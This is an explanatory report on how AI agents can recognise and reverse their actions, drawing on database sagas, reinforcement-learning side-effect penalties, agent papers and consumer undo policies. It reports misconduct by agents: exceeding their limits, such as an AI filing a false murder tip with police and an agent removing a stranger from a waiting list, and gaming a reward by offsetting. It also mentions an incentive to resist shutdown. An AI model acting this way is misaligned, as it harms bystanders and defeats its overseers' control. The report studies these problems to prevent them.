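| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | Submitted a false tip about a murder | Marked as spam before reaching investigators; later disclosed by Anthropic | Police website, then Anthropic | 81 days until the police were told | No known loss to the investigation |

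## Theory: which actions can be reversed, and how an agent could tell in advance

As the Replit case showed, an agent can be wrong about what its user can reverse. Mostly in the 1980s, database researchers worked out what a system needs in order to reverse a step. AI researchers have since tried to build agents that recognise an irreversible step before taking it, which has turned out to be harder.

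### Why rollback stops working at the commit

A database can roll back a transaction because it keeps a log. In Gray's scheme, each change adds a record to the log with the old value, the new value and a link to the transaction's previous record. To roll back, the database follows the links from the last record to the first and restores each old value. A crash may interrupt the rollback, so every undo step has to be safe to repeat. Gray's scheme numbers the changes so that the database can check whether an old value is already in place before writing it again.

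The log is not enough, because other people use the same data. Suppose one transaction sells a seat on a flight and lowers the number of free seats from 3 to 2. A second transaction reads the 2, sells a ticket at a higher fare because the flight is filling up, and commits. If the first transaction now rolls back, the second customer has paid a higher fare because of a sale that was undone. Fully undoing the first transaction would mean also undoing the second, which has already committed. Databases therefore hide a transaction's changes until it commits, usually with locks that make other transactions wait for the record.

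Committing a transaction releases its locks. The old values may stay in the log for years, and the database could still write them back, but it can no longer guarantee that nobody has used the new ones. Better backups don't help, because other people may already have acted on the new values.

Holding the locks for longer isn't practical either. An agent planning a trip may work for ten minutes, or wait overnight for its user to answer a question, and no airline would freeze its seat records for that long. Korth, Silberschatz and Levy made the same objection to locking during long transactions in general. Gray's example was a human travel agent who deals with airlines, car rental firms and hotels for a customer. Each deal is a complete transaction for the company involved. If the customer drops the trip, the travel agent cannot abort those deals and has to make further ones that cancel them.

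### Real actions

Gray sorted actions by what the system must do if a transaction fails. Writing to a temporary file needs no undoing. Ordinary changes to records are "protected" actions, which the system can and must undo. The remaining actions are "real" ones, which cannot be undone, such as dispensing cash or operating an aeroplane's wings. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. He also counted the commit as a real action, because once a system has declared a transaction permanent, it cannot withdraw the declaration.

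A log can't reverse a real action such as dispensing cash, so Gray's design postpones it. The system writes the intended action to the log, completes every other step that might fail, commits, and only then dispenses the cash. Each postponed action has a sequence number, so a restart after a crash doesn't pay the customer twice. Web services now use idempotency keys for much the same purpose. These are labels that stop a server from carrying out the same request more than once.

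An agent could follow the same rule by sending the invitations only after the restaurant has confirmed the table. But postponing an action protects only against problems that appear before the commit. If a customer types in the wrong amount, the machine will still pay it out once everything else is in order.

### The saga

Garcia-Molina and Salem designed the saga for jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. The programmer divides the job into steps T1 to Tn, each of which commits as soon as it finishes, and writes compensations C1 to Cn−1, one for every step but the last. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step runs:

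T1, T2, …, Tn

or the job fails after some step j, and the system compensates for the finished steps, starting with the most recent:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The step that failed needs no compensation because it never committed, so an ordinary rollback undoes its changes. The last step needs none because the saga is over once it commits. As each earlier step ends, the program specifies the matching compensation and any details it will need, such as a booking number, and the system writes these to the log. After a crash, the system can use the log to find which compensations it still has to run.

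Some jobs are better resumed after a crash than reversed. A bank calculating interest on every account, for example, gains nothing by undoing the half it has finished. For such jobs, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed saving the program's position between steps and restarting from there, which removes the need for compensations as long as every step eventually succeeds.

A saga can work perfectly and still leave things different from how they were before it started. Suppose a user keeps $1,000 in a travel account. An agent buys a flight from it for $400, then reserves a hotel with a $150 deposit, and finally tries to charge the rest of the hotel bill to a credit card. If a customer cancels, the airline keeps $60 and the hotel keeps $30. The flight has three free seats at the start, and two other customers buy seats while the agent is working.

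| Event | Travel account | Free seats |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | 3 |
| T1: agent buys the flight | $600 | 2 |
| T2: agent reserves the hotel | $450 | 2 |
| Two other customers buy seats | $450 | 0 |
| T3: bank declines the card | $450 | 0 |
| C2: agent cancels the hotel, less $30 | $570 | 0 |
| C1: agent cancels the flight, less $60 | $910 | 1 |

The saga has worked as guaranteed, but the user has lost $90, and someone else may have lost more. While the flight was full, another customer could have looked for a seat, found none and bought a train ticket. Cancelling the booking frees a seat too late for that person, and the saga has no record of their search.

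A compensation must also not simply restore the old value, as Garcia-Molina and Salem pointed out with a similar example. The record showed 3 free seats when the agent began. If C1 restored that number, the airline would offer two seats that other people had already bought. C1 has to add one to the current number instead.

The last step of a saga never needs a compensation, so a designer can put the step that is hardest to reverse there, much as Gray postponed real actions. This helps only with failures that the system detects. If all three steps succeed but the agent has booked the wrong weekend, the saga ends normally and no compensation runs. Most of the agents in the case reports made this kind of mistake.

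### What changes on the open web

Garcia-Molina and Salem imagined that programmers would write the steps and their compensations in advance, and that one system would run both. An agent working across other companies' websites usually has no such arrangement.

An agent may not know what action would compensate for an earlier one. Gray believed that most business transactions already had a counterpart that cancels them, but Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted that compensations might be difficult to write in some applications. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that the logic is hard to generalise, because each compensation is specific to an application and needs enough information about what the original step did. An agent on an unfamiliar booking site can guess that a booking can be cancelled, but perhaps not the fee or the deadline. Reversing a cancellation is harder, because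 many sites let a customer cancel a reservation but few let anyone reinstate one. Some recent systems, such as SagaLLM, generate the compensations when they plan the job, but the agent may not have permission to carry them out.

The obstacle at the gym was apparently permission, since the server would not let an ordinary customer add someone else. In a saga, as described in 1987, a system that could run a step could also run its compensation, the step that undoes it. On the web, each company decides who may take an action and, separately, who may undo it.

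The last difficulty is that other people may act before an action is reversed. Sagas allow for this, as the airline seats show, but only where the compensation gives a sensible result whatever has happened in between. Addition and subtraction have this property, so taking one seat, selling two to other people and returning one leaves the same total in any order. Gray noted that one commercial database already used this property, and that nobody knew how far the technique would generalise.

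Adding a name back to a queue doesn't always reverse its removal. Suppose a waiting list has A, B, C and D on it, in that order. An agent removes A, E joins, and then the agent adds A again. If the software adds names at the bottom, the order is now B, C, D, E, A. Without the agent's actions, it would have been A, B, C, D, E. A check that only counted names would pass, even though A has gone from first to last.

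Compensations can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem considered a compensation with a bug that would make it fail every time it ran, leaving the saga stuck. They suggested writing a second version that reaches the same result by a different method, or having a programmer fix the bug and run the compensation again. They called the manual fix inelegant but practical, since a waiting saga holds no locks and delays nobody else. In Gray's similar last resort, the compensation sends a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". A customer's agent can't call on a programmer at the gym's software company, so the nearest equivalent would be to promptly message the staff and ask them to put the member back.

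### Reversibility in planning

If compensation may not be available afterwards, an agent needs to know beforehand which actions it can take back. In classical planning, an action is reversible if further actions can lead back to the state before it, and the program has a complete model of what each action requires and changes. An action may be reversible in every state where the agent can take it, or only in some.

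A customer who can add and remove only their own name can undo leaving the waiting list only if they were last. Rejoining puts them at the end, so from any other position they end up behind people who used to be behind them.

An organiser who can remove anyone from the class waiting list, but can add people only at the bottom, can still undo a removal. Suppose the organiser removes A from the list A, B, C, D. Adding A back gives B, C, D, A. The organiser can then remove and re-add B, then C, then D, which restores the original order. Planning theory counts the removal as reversible because it considers only the final state. B might disagree, since a place in the class could come free while B is last.

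Planning researchers call an action uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it from every starting state. Flipping a two-way switch is uniformly reversible because flipping it again always undoes it. Moving an appointment to 3 p.m. can also be reversed whatever its original time, but the reverse depends on that time, so an agent that didn't note it beforehand cannot choose the right action. *POLAR* credits Chrpa, Morak and Faber (2024) with refining the idea, and their work also covers actions with uncertain outcomes, where a return to the starting state may be guaranteed or only possible.

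These definitions are exact, but applying them requires a correct model of what each action does. A planner with such a model can search for a way to reverse an action before taking it. Websites rarely publish one.

### Penalising the loss of options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, wanted agents to avoid needless damage without a designer having to list every kind. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an action leaves the agent able to reach fewer states.

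The measure starts with R(x; y), which describes how easily an agent in state x can get to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In the simplest version, the length of the route doesn't matter, and R is the agent's best chance of ever arriving. A discounted version gives lower values to longer routes. If s is the state the agent is in now, s′ is a baseline state for comparison and |S| is the number of possible states, the penalty is:

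d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x. Taking the maximum with zero penalizes the agent for losing options without rewarding it for gaining new ones. The reward at each step is r − β·d, where r is the task reward and β is the weight on the penalty d.

For example, in a row of four squares, an agent stands on square 1 and a box is on square 2. The agent can push the box to the right but can't pull it or climb over it. From this start, the agent can reach all six arrangements in which it is to the left of the box. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the box stays on square 2.

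| Agent's choice | Arrangements still reachable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Push the box once | 5 of 6 | 1/6 |
| Push the box twice | 3 of 6 | 1/2 |

One push makes only the starting arrangement unreachable. A second push puts the box against the end wall permanently and makes two more arrangements unreachable. If the second push earned one extra point and the penalty applied once, at the end, the agent would stop after the first push whenever β was above 3. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the start would be 1 after either one push or two, so it would give the agent no reason to stop at one.

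Krakovna and colleagues tested the same difference in a slightly larger world. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one for each move, and a box stood in the way. The shortest route required pushing the box into a corner, where it would get stuck, while a longer route left the box movable. The agent always took the harmful route under the simpler penalty, but learned to take the safe one almost perfectly under relative reachability.

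These results were a proof of concept in tiny worlds. The program computed reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that this is infeasible in anything much more complex. They also chose β for each world using a score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers really wanted. Someone deploying an agent would not have that score.

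In principle, the measure would have given the right warning at the gym. After the cancellation, the agent could no longer reach any state with the stranger in first place, while such a state would have remained reachable if the agent had done nothing. But the agent could have calculated this only if it knew beforehand that the server would refuse to add the stranger back. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so a stranger's place in a queue counts for no more than the position of a box. Krakovna and colleagues suggested adding weights, perhaps learned from people's feedback.

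### Offsetting

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be reached again. An agent penalized for departing from that state, using a measure called relative reachability, learned to take the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

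Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this, because the customer eats the sushi either way. But it also gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a moving belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so leaving it intact counted as a departure from what would have happened. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

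Researchers call this offsetting, and it would be easy to reproduce with an agent that runs errands. If the agent received a reward for booking a medical appointment and a continuing penalty for every change to the calendar, its best strategy could be to book the appointment and then cancel it.

Krakovna and colleagues removed the incentive by changing the baseline again, to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it. The method also simulates what follows if the agent does nothing more, to catch delayed damage such as putting a vase on a belt that will carry it off the edge. With this baseline, none of the penalties led to offsetting in the vase test.

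Penalizing an agent for an action's future effects only when it acts removes its incentive to undo the results of its task, but also its incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent was already penalized for the future breakage when it opened the door, so it has no further reason to close it. The paper suggests that an agent should reverse changes it made only as a means to the task, such as opening the door, and leave alone the results that were the point of the task.

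That seems right, but to apply it, the agent has to know why the user wanted the task done. An agent that makes a private folder public so that a colleague can download a file should make the folder private again afterwards, unless the user wanted the folder to be public. The tool calls can be identical in both cases.

The follow-up paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) measures harm by how well the agent could still carry out other tasks later, and leaves the choice of baseline to whoever uses the method. According to Lindner and colleagues, the method would permit all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so the agent would lose reward by undoing it. They objected that a reward large enough to prevent undoing might also be large enough to make other damage worthwhile. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and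 an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody had solved the problem.

### Learning reversibility from experience

Other researchers had agents learn through practice which actions they could reverse. In *Leave No Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained an agent both to do its task and to return to the start. As the agent got better at returning, it also learned to estimate its chance of getting back from any given position. It didn't take actions that would make that estimate too low.

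Requiring an agent to always be able to return to its starting state makes sense for a robot that someone would otherwise have to pick up after every attempt. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this is too strict as a general rule, since the agent could never make an omelette. The rule would also prevent an office agent from sending an email.

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility without having the agent practise returning to earlier states. They trained a model to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. People can do this with photographs of a whole egg and a broken one, because a broken egg doesn't become whole again. If the model always predicts the order correctly, the change between the two observations is probably irreversible. If it does no better than chance, the agent has presumably gone back and forth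 between them.

The method needs no human labels, but it can mistake what users usually do for what the software allows. If everyone in the training data archives messages after reading them and nobody moves one back to the inbox, archiving will look permanent even though a button reverses it. The opposite error is possible when an action can be reversed only for a limited time. If most users in the data restore deleted files within a day, deletion will look reversible even for a file that has been in the bin for a month.

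A more basic problem also kept this research from carrying over directly to agents that use people's accounts. Learning from experience requires trying things, and as the gym case showed, a trial on a live system has real effects. Most of this research used simulations because a simulated box can be put back on its starting square after every attempt.

For language-model agents, some researchers instead use labels written in advance. In *POLAR*, published in October 2026, a person describes how each tool can be reversed. A tool may have an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, or a compensation that loses something, such as a cancellation fee. A tool that uses something up or affects the outside world scores zero. Before the agent makes a change, *POLAR* looks for a sequence of reversing steps and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the main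 tests, it blocked any call that scored below 0.8 out of 1.

The results give little reason to think that the detailed labels caused the benefit. *POLAR* raised average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of task. A separate test on airline bookings kept only the labels for exact inverses. None of the airline tools had an exact inverse, so the system blocked nearly every change. Scores improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of labels. Weak agents may have done better just because the system stopped them from acting. In the retail tests, *POLAR* often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for, and scores usually fell.

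### Action classes and the reversibility ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) also starts from labels but addresses the more theoretical question of how much an agent can still adapt if the user changes their mind while it is working. The paper sorts actions into four classes.

- **Idempotent (I):** the action changes nothing outside the agent, as with a search.
- **Reversible (R):** another action cancels it exactly, as deleting a file cancels creating it.
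- **Compensable (K):** no exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves an acceptable result, as when an airline cancels a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible (X):** no compensation exists, or it costs too much, as with deleting the only copy of some data.

The reversibility ratio of a task, written ρ, is the share of the available tools that are in class I or R. If an agent has twelve tools and nine of them are in these classes, ρ is 0.75.

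The paper's first result is that a user's change of mind carries no penalty if it conflicts with an I action, and usually a small one if it conflicts with an R action. A conflict with a K action always carries a penalty, and a conflict with an X action makes the new request impossible to satisfy in full. Zhai, Li and Wang acknowledge that this follows directly from the definitions, but it implies that a service can remove these penalties by adding a way to cancel, while a more capable model cannot remove them.

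A corollary, that the expected number of actions with unavoidable costs in a run of n actions is at least (1 − ρ)n, is less secure. ρ is a proportion of the agent's tools, but the number of such actions depends on how often the agent calls each tool. Suppose half of an agent's tools are searches and half are bookings, so that ρ is 0.5. If it makes eleven searches and one booking, the formula predicts at least six actions with unavoidable costs, but only the booking has them. The corollary would hold if agents used all their tools equally often, which the paper doesn't assume and which seems unlikely.

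According to the main theorem, the agent should go back to just before the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new request, compensate for what followed and continue from there. This removes the conflict without discarding the good work done before it. It is the choice that takes the least effort, provided that going back further never takes less and that only K and X actions can conflict with the new request.

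Zhai, Li and Wang tested the rule on simulated tasks in which an agent planned an event, arranged travel or published a report. Just after the agent's first K or X action, the user made a request that contradicted that action. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. Over 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, following the rule scored 3.07 on average and wasted 0.78 steps, while compensating for everything and starting again scored 3.17 and wasted 11.41 steps. The difference in scores was not statistically clear. The rule also saved work with two other models.

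The evidence that the ratio predicts difficulty is weaker. The table gives average scores for DeepSeek-V3 at four ratios.

| Method | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the new request from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Start again | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Carry on with the new request, reversing nothing | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
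| Ignore the new request | 1.96 | 2.47 | 2.15 | 1.93 |

Scores for going back fell once the tasks included any K or X tools, but didn't fall steadily after that. The paper reports that at a ratio of 0.25 the rule scored 0.87 below an agent that knew the request from the start, but its own figures give a gap of 0.44, smaller than at 0.5 or 0.75. Going back scored higher than carrying on only at a ratio of 0.75. The scores at each ratio also don't average to the overall scores, so the two sets may come from different runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, following the rule scored 2.07 and ignoring the user's request scored 2.08. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the rule saves work than that it gets good results.

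The whole theory depends on correct labels. The first result holds for an action's real class, but an agent has only the label that somebody gave the action, and the paper's definitions leave room for error. The formula for the I class requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of deleting a file. The accompanying text makes clear that Zhai, Li and Wang mean actions that change nothing, but a developer who applied the formula alone could label a deletion as having nothing to undo.

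The R class has a similar gap. One of the paper's examples is setting a flag (an on/off setting), which the agent reverses by unsetting it. If the flag was already on, setting it does nothing, and "reversing" that turns off something the user had chosen. An exact inverse also has to work after other people have acted. If A was last on the waiting list, removing A and adding A back may restore the original order, but not if E has joined in between, so a single label for "remove from list" cannot be right in both situations.

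The rule looks for conflicts only among K and X actions, so a wrong label can make it miss one. Suppose a developer marks "cancel hotel" as reversible because the agent can book again. If the agent cancels a room and the user then asks to keep it, the search skips the cancellation. If the search finds no other conflict, the agent reverses nothing, and the room stays cancelled unless the model notices the problem while making its new plan. If the search finds an earlier conflict, the agent does try to book the room again, but the hotel may have given it to someone else by then, and the published algorithm has no step to check whether the booking succeeded.

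The experiments could not expose this weakness because the simulated tools came with their labels, and none of the reported tests varied whether those labels were right. An agent can allow for some doubt by treating an unfamiliar action as irreversible until it finds evidence that the action can be undone. It would then ask the user more questions and refuse some actions needlessly, but wrongly treating an action as reversible could make a stranger lose their place in a queue.

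## Inspection and usage data: where consumer software has no way back

What an agent can reverse depends largely on the services it uses. Companies describe the limits in customer help pages and developer documentation, but their staff may do more for someone who asks than the official policy allows, as the PocketOS case showed.

### Why undo is easy in a document and hard in a shared service

A person editing a document on their own computer is usually its only writer. The program keeps the recent history in its own memory, and nobody else has seen the latest edit or acted on it, so all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration hold.

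Undoing an action is harder for a restaurant's booking service. Suppose a diner's agent cancels a table for 7 p.m. by mistake, and five minutes later a stranger books it. The service may still have the old booking on file and could quickly restore it, but two parties would then have a claim to one table. The diner could get it back only if the stranger, who did nothing wrong, lost it. The simplest policy for the restaurant is to treat the cancellation as final and let the diner book again if there is space.

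Undo can work even when people share what is being changed. Some online editors can reverse one person's edits to a shared document while keeping everyone else's. This works because one person adding a paragraph doesn't stop another from adding one too. Undo is hardest when the agent has given up something scarce that somebody else is waiting for, such as the last table at a restaurant.

### What customers can reverse, and for how long

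For email, "undo" is mostly a delay before sending. Gmail gives the sender five seconds to click "Undo" and lets them extend this to 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, nobody can recall the message. Outlook.com, Microsoft's mail service for personal accounts, also delays messages for up to 30 seconds, but only if the user turns this on.

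Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email* also describes a true recall, which removes a message from the recipient's mailbox. It works only if the sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient hasn't opened the message. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, the system retries for up to 24 hours. A user may therefore be able to recall an email that an agent sent to the wrong colleague, but not one it sent to a customer.

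Deleted files are much easier to recover. Google keeps a deleted Drive file in a trash folder for 30 days, during which the owner can restore it. Once the trash is emptied, the user can't restore the file, but an administrator may still be able to help. According to the University of Michigan's *Google*, a guide to recovering mail and files, its technical staff have 25 days to attempt a restoration, with no guarantee of success. They can't recover deleted drafts, spam or labels. An agent that empties the trash while tidying up therefore leaves the user with less time to recover the file, and the user has to ask someone else to do it.

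People with access to a shared file can still open it after it is moved to the trash, until Google deletes it permanently. If an agent shares a confidential file by mistake, putting the file in the trash doesn't stop those people from reading it.

Online shops let customers cancel a purchase for a limited time, usually until someone packs it. Amazon gives British customers about thirty minutes to cancel an order. American customers can cancel until the item enters the shipping process, according to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders*. If an outside seller ships the order, the customer typically has one business day to cancel, and the seller has to approve any cancellation once the order is in fulfilment. A customer who misses the deadline can refuse the parcel or return it.

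The British page adds that nobody can reinstate an order cancelled by mistake. If an agent cancels the wrong order, the customer has to buy the item again, presumably at the current price and only if it is still in stock.

Under the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013), airlines must do one of two things for flights booked at least seven days before departure: let customers cancel within 24 hours without penalty, or hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment. One Mile at Time's *Can You Cancel Flights For A Refund Within 24 Hours Of Booking?* describes the rule as help for people who pick the wrong date or misspell a name, and an agent could easily make the same errors. Because an airline can offer the hold instead of free cancellation, an agent that pays immediately may lose its only chance to back out for free.

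Airbnb gives guests 24 hours to cancel a stay of less than 28 nights for a full refund, if the host confirmed the booking at least seven days before check-in. Some non-refundable hotel listings are exempt. The seven-day condition in both rules presumably gives the seller time to find another customer, but it also means that neither rule covers an agent's last-minute booking for the coming weekend.

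Payments between individuals are the hardest to reverse. According to *Cancel Payment*, the American payment app Venmo sends money to the recipient right away, and users can cancel a payment only while it is still pending. Zelle's *Help Center* says users can cancel only if the recipient hasn't enrolled. PayPal's *What can I do if I sent a payment* says they can cancel while the payment is unclaimed. Once the recipient has the money, the sender has to ask for it back, though PayPal users can also open a dispute if they marked the payment as being for goods or services.

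An agent that pays the wrong person makes work for that person too. Venmo tells anyone who receives money from a stranger to contact its support team instead of returning the money themselves, so even a recipient who wants to help has to wait for the company.

Deleting an account often starts a waiting period. Facebook, for example, has long given people 30 days to cancel by logging back in. After such a period, there may be nothing to recover, and *Task-State Governance* gives deleting account archives as an example of an irreversible action. Publishing a public post is harder to reverse than deleting one. Instagram keeps most deleted posts for up to 30 days so that the author can restore them. An author can delete a published post at any time, but as Waghmare and Sufi point out, its readers may still know what it said.

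| Action | Time limit | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email with Gmail | 5 seconds, or up to 30 if the user changes the setting | Sender |
| Send an email with Outlook.com | Up to 30 seconds, if the user has turned the delay on | Sender |
| Send an email within one organisation using Outlook | Until the recipient opens it | Sender |
| Move a file or message to Google's trash | 30 days | Owner |
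| Permanently delete it (University of Michigan accounts) | 25 days, without guarantee | Technical staff |
| Order from Amazon | About 30 minutes in the UK; until shipping begins in the US | Customer, or later the seller in some cases |
| Cancel an Amazon order | None | Nobody |
| Book a flight covered by the US rule | 24 hours, if booked at least 7 days ahead | Passenger, unless the airline offers a hold instead |
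| Book an Airbnb stay under 28 nights | 24 hours, if confirmed at least 7 days ahead | Guest |
| Pay someone by Venmo, Zelle or PayPal | Until the recipient has the money | Sender; afterwards usually the recipient |
| Delete a Facebook account | 30 days | Account holder |
| Publish a post | None for what people have already read | Nobody; the author can remove the post itself |

### Why the way back is missing

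Some products offer undo on screen but leave it out of the API. Google's *REST Resource* lists eleven operations that a program can perform on Gmail messages. They include sending a message, moving one to the trash and restoring it, but none cancels a sent message. A developer can imitate Gmail's delay by having the agent save a draft and wait before sending it. The wait could be an hour instead of 30 seconds, giving the user a realistic chance to read the message.

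The API can also be more destructive than the user interface. Google's *Method* describes an operation that deletes a Gmail message immediately and permanently, and advises programmers to use the trash instead. A similar operation for Drive skips the trash and, if the target is a folder, also deletes everything in it that the user owns. A person who presses the ordinary delete button in either product has 30 days to restore the item, but an agent using the API has that time only if its developer chose the operation that moves items to the trash. Railway's old API was also more destructive than its user interface when the PocketOS agent used it.

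Permanent deletion in Gmail requires the broadest permission the service offers, so developers can prevent an agent from permanently deleting mail by granting it a narrower one.

A program's request for a reversal may not take effect immediately. Amazon's *Steps to Cancel Orders* is for programmers who work with Buy with Prime, a service that lets other online shops use Amazon's delivery. It warns that requesting a cancellation does not guarantee it, and tells programmers to subscribe to order notifications. An agent that treats an accepted request as a completed cancellation could tell its user that the order is cancelled while the parcel is on its way.

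A service may also enforce its limits only in its interface, as some readers guessed had happened at the gym. An agent that writes its own requests can then take an action that nobody expected from a customer, and the service is unlikely to have a button for reversing it.

Another cause is that services often let a customer remove something but not put it back, as apparently happened at the gym. A business has more reason to restrict adding bookings than removing them, because adding one uses capacity that other customers want and removing one frees it. This reasoning fails when the booking belongs to somebody else, because removing it harms that person.

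Keeping the old state also takes storage. Before making a change, tools in *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating agents that work on the same data, save whatever they would need to reverse it. Files in Google's trash count towards the user's storage limit until Google deletes them.

A longer undo period protects people from mistaken deletions, but it also takes up storage and keeps data that they meant to get rid of. Someone who throws away a medical letter, for example, may well want it gone. Google Drive used to keep files in the trash until the user emptied it. When Google (2020) introduced the 30-day limit, it said the change would match Gmail and help ensure that files people put in the trash were actually deleted.

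Finally, designers chose many of these limits for people watching the screen. A five-second undo window is enough for someone who spots a typo while pressing "Send", but much less useful to someone who has left an agent to work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of all turns in Claude Code lasted longer than about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If an agent sent an email at the start of a typical turn and the user read about it at the end, even Gmail's longest undo window would have closed. The longest turns could outlast Amazon's half hour. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents that run errands may work at a different pace from coding agents, but an undo window measured in seconds leaves little time in either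 case.

People also tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching. Interrupting an agent can prevent its next action, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

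An agent could press "Undo" well within five seconds if it had access to the button and knew it had made a mistake. But often only the user knows that the message went to the wrong Sarah.

### What the rules require

The main international standard for accessible websites deals directly with mistakes of this kind, yet a site can meet it without offering undo. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the standard as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, or WCAG. Criterion 3.3.4 covers web pages that create legal commitments, carry out financial transactions, change or delete data that the user controls, or submit test answers. At least one of three things must be true:

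- the user can reverse the submission;
- the page checks what the user entered for errors and gives them a chance to correct it;
- the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it.

An airline can therefore sell a non-refundable ticket and comply by showing a summary page first. That is a reasonable compromise, since the criterion aims to protect people with disabilities from costly mistakes, and requiring every sale to be reversible would be unworkable. But it relies on a person reading the summary. If an agent operating the page chooses the wrong date, the same agent also confirms it. The automatic check doesn't help much either, because the wrong date is usually still valid. And because the criterion applies to web pages, an agent that calls the API directly may never see a summary.

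An agent's own software can ask the user to confirm instead. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests when a task needs dozens of actions. Anthropic partly addresses this with a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent starts. The user would then catch a plan to email every customer, but not an address that the agent gets wrong halfway through.

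European law goes further and requires a way to undo some purchases. Consumers in the EU can generally withdraw from a contract made online within 14 days. Since 19 June 2026, under Directive 2023/2673, a business that sells through a website or app has also had to provide a withdrawal function there. The function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer fills in a short statement and confirms it, and the business has to acknowledge it.

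If an agent buys shoes by mistake, this function is close to an undo button, although the buyer has to send the shoes back for a refund and the sale isn't erased. It doesn't help with many of the errands people give to agents. The underlying right of withdrawal excludes accommodation, car hire, catering and leisure services that the contract ties to a specific date or period, so a business doesn't have to provide the function for hotel rooms, concert tickets or dated sports classes. The reason given in the 2011 directive that created the exception is that the business has set aside capacity it may struggle to fill again. Shared services are hard to undo because of the same scarcity.

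The function, which cancels purchases, also provides no way to reinstate a contract after an agent has withdrawn from the wrong one.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers a person's mistake in dealing with another party's "electronic agent". The term predates today's AI agents and includes any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, such as a shop's automated checkout. Someone who mistakenly orders 100 mugs instead of 10 can cancel the order if the checkout gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also notify the shop promptly on learning of the mistake, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the mugs, and not have used or benefited from them.

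Section 10 protects an individual who made an error, so if the buyer's own AI agent typed 100, a shop could argue that the individual made none. A court might answer that the agent's act counts as the buyer's, but the text doesn't settle this. A review page at checkout would defeat the claim anyway, since it offers a chance to correct the order, even if only an agent saw it. Like WCAG, section 10 encourages businesses to add a confirmation step but lets them make the sale final afterwards. The ordinary law of mistake governs cases outside section 10.

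All three rules protect the customer who made the transaction. None would have helped the stranger on the gym's waiting list, who had made no error and had no purchase to withdraw from.

### How many tools are irreversible

Help pages cover one product at a time. Waghmare and Sufi tried to count more systematically by sorting the tools that developers offer to agents into five classes. The table simplifies their definitions and gives an example of each class from their registry.

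| Class | Meaning | Example | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Viewing pending changes to a project | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Recording a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
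| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Running a command that changes a database | Never act alone |

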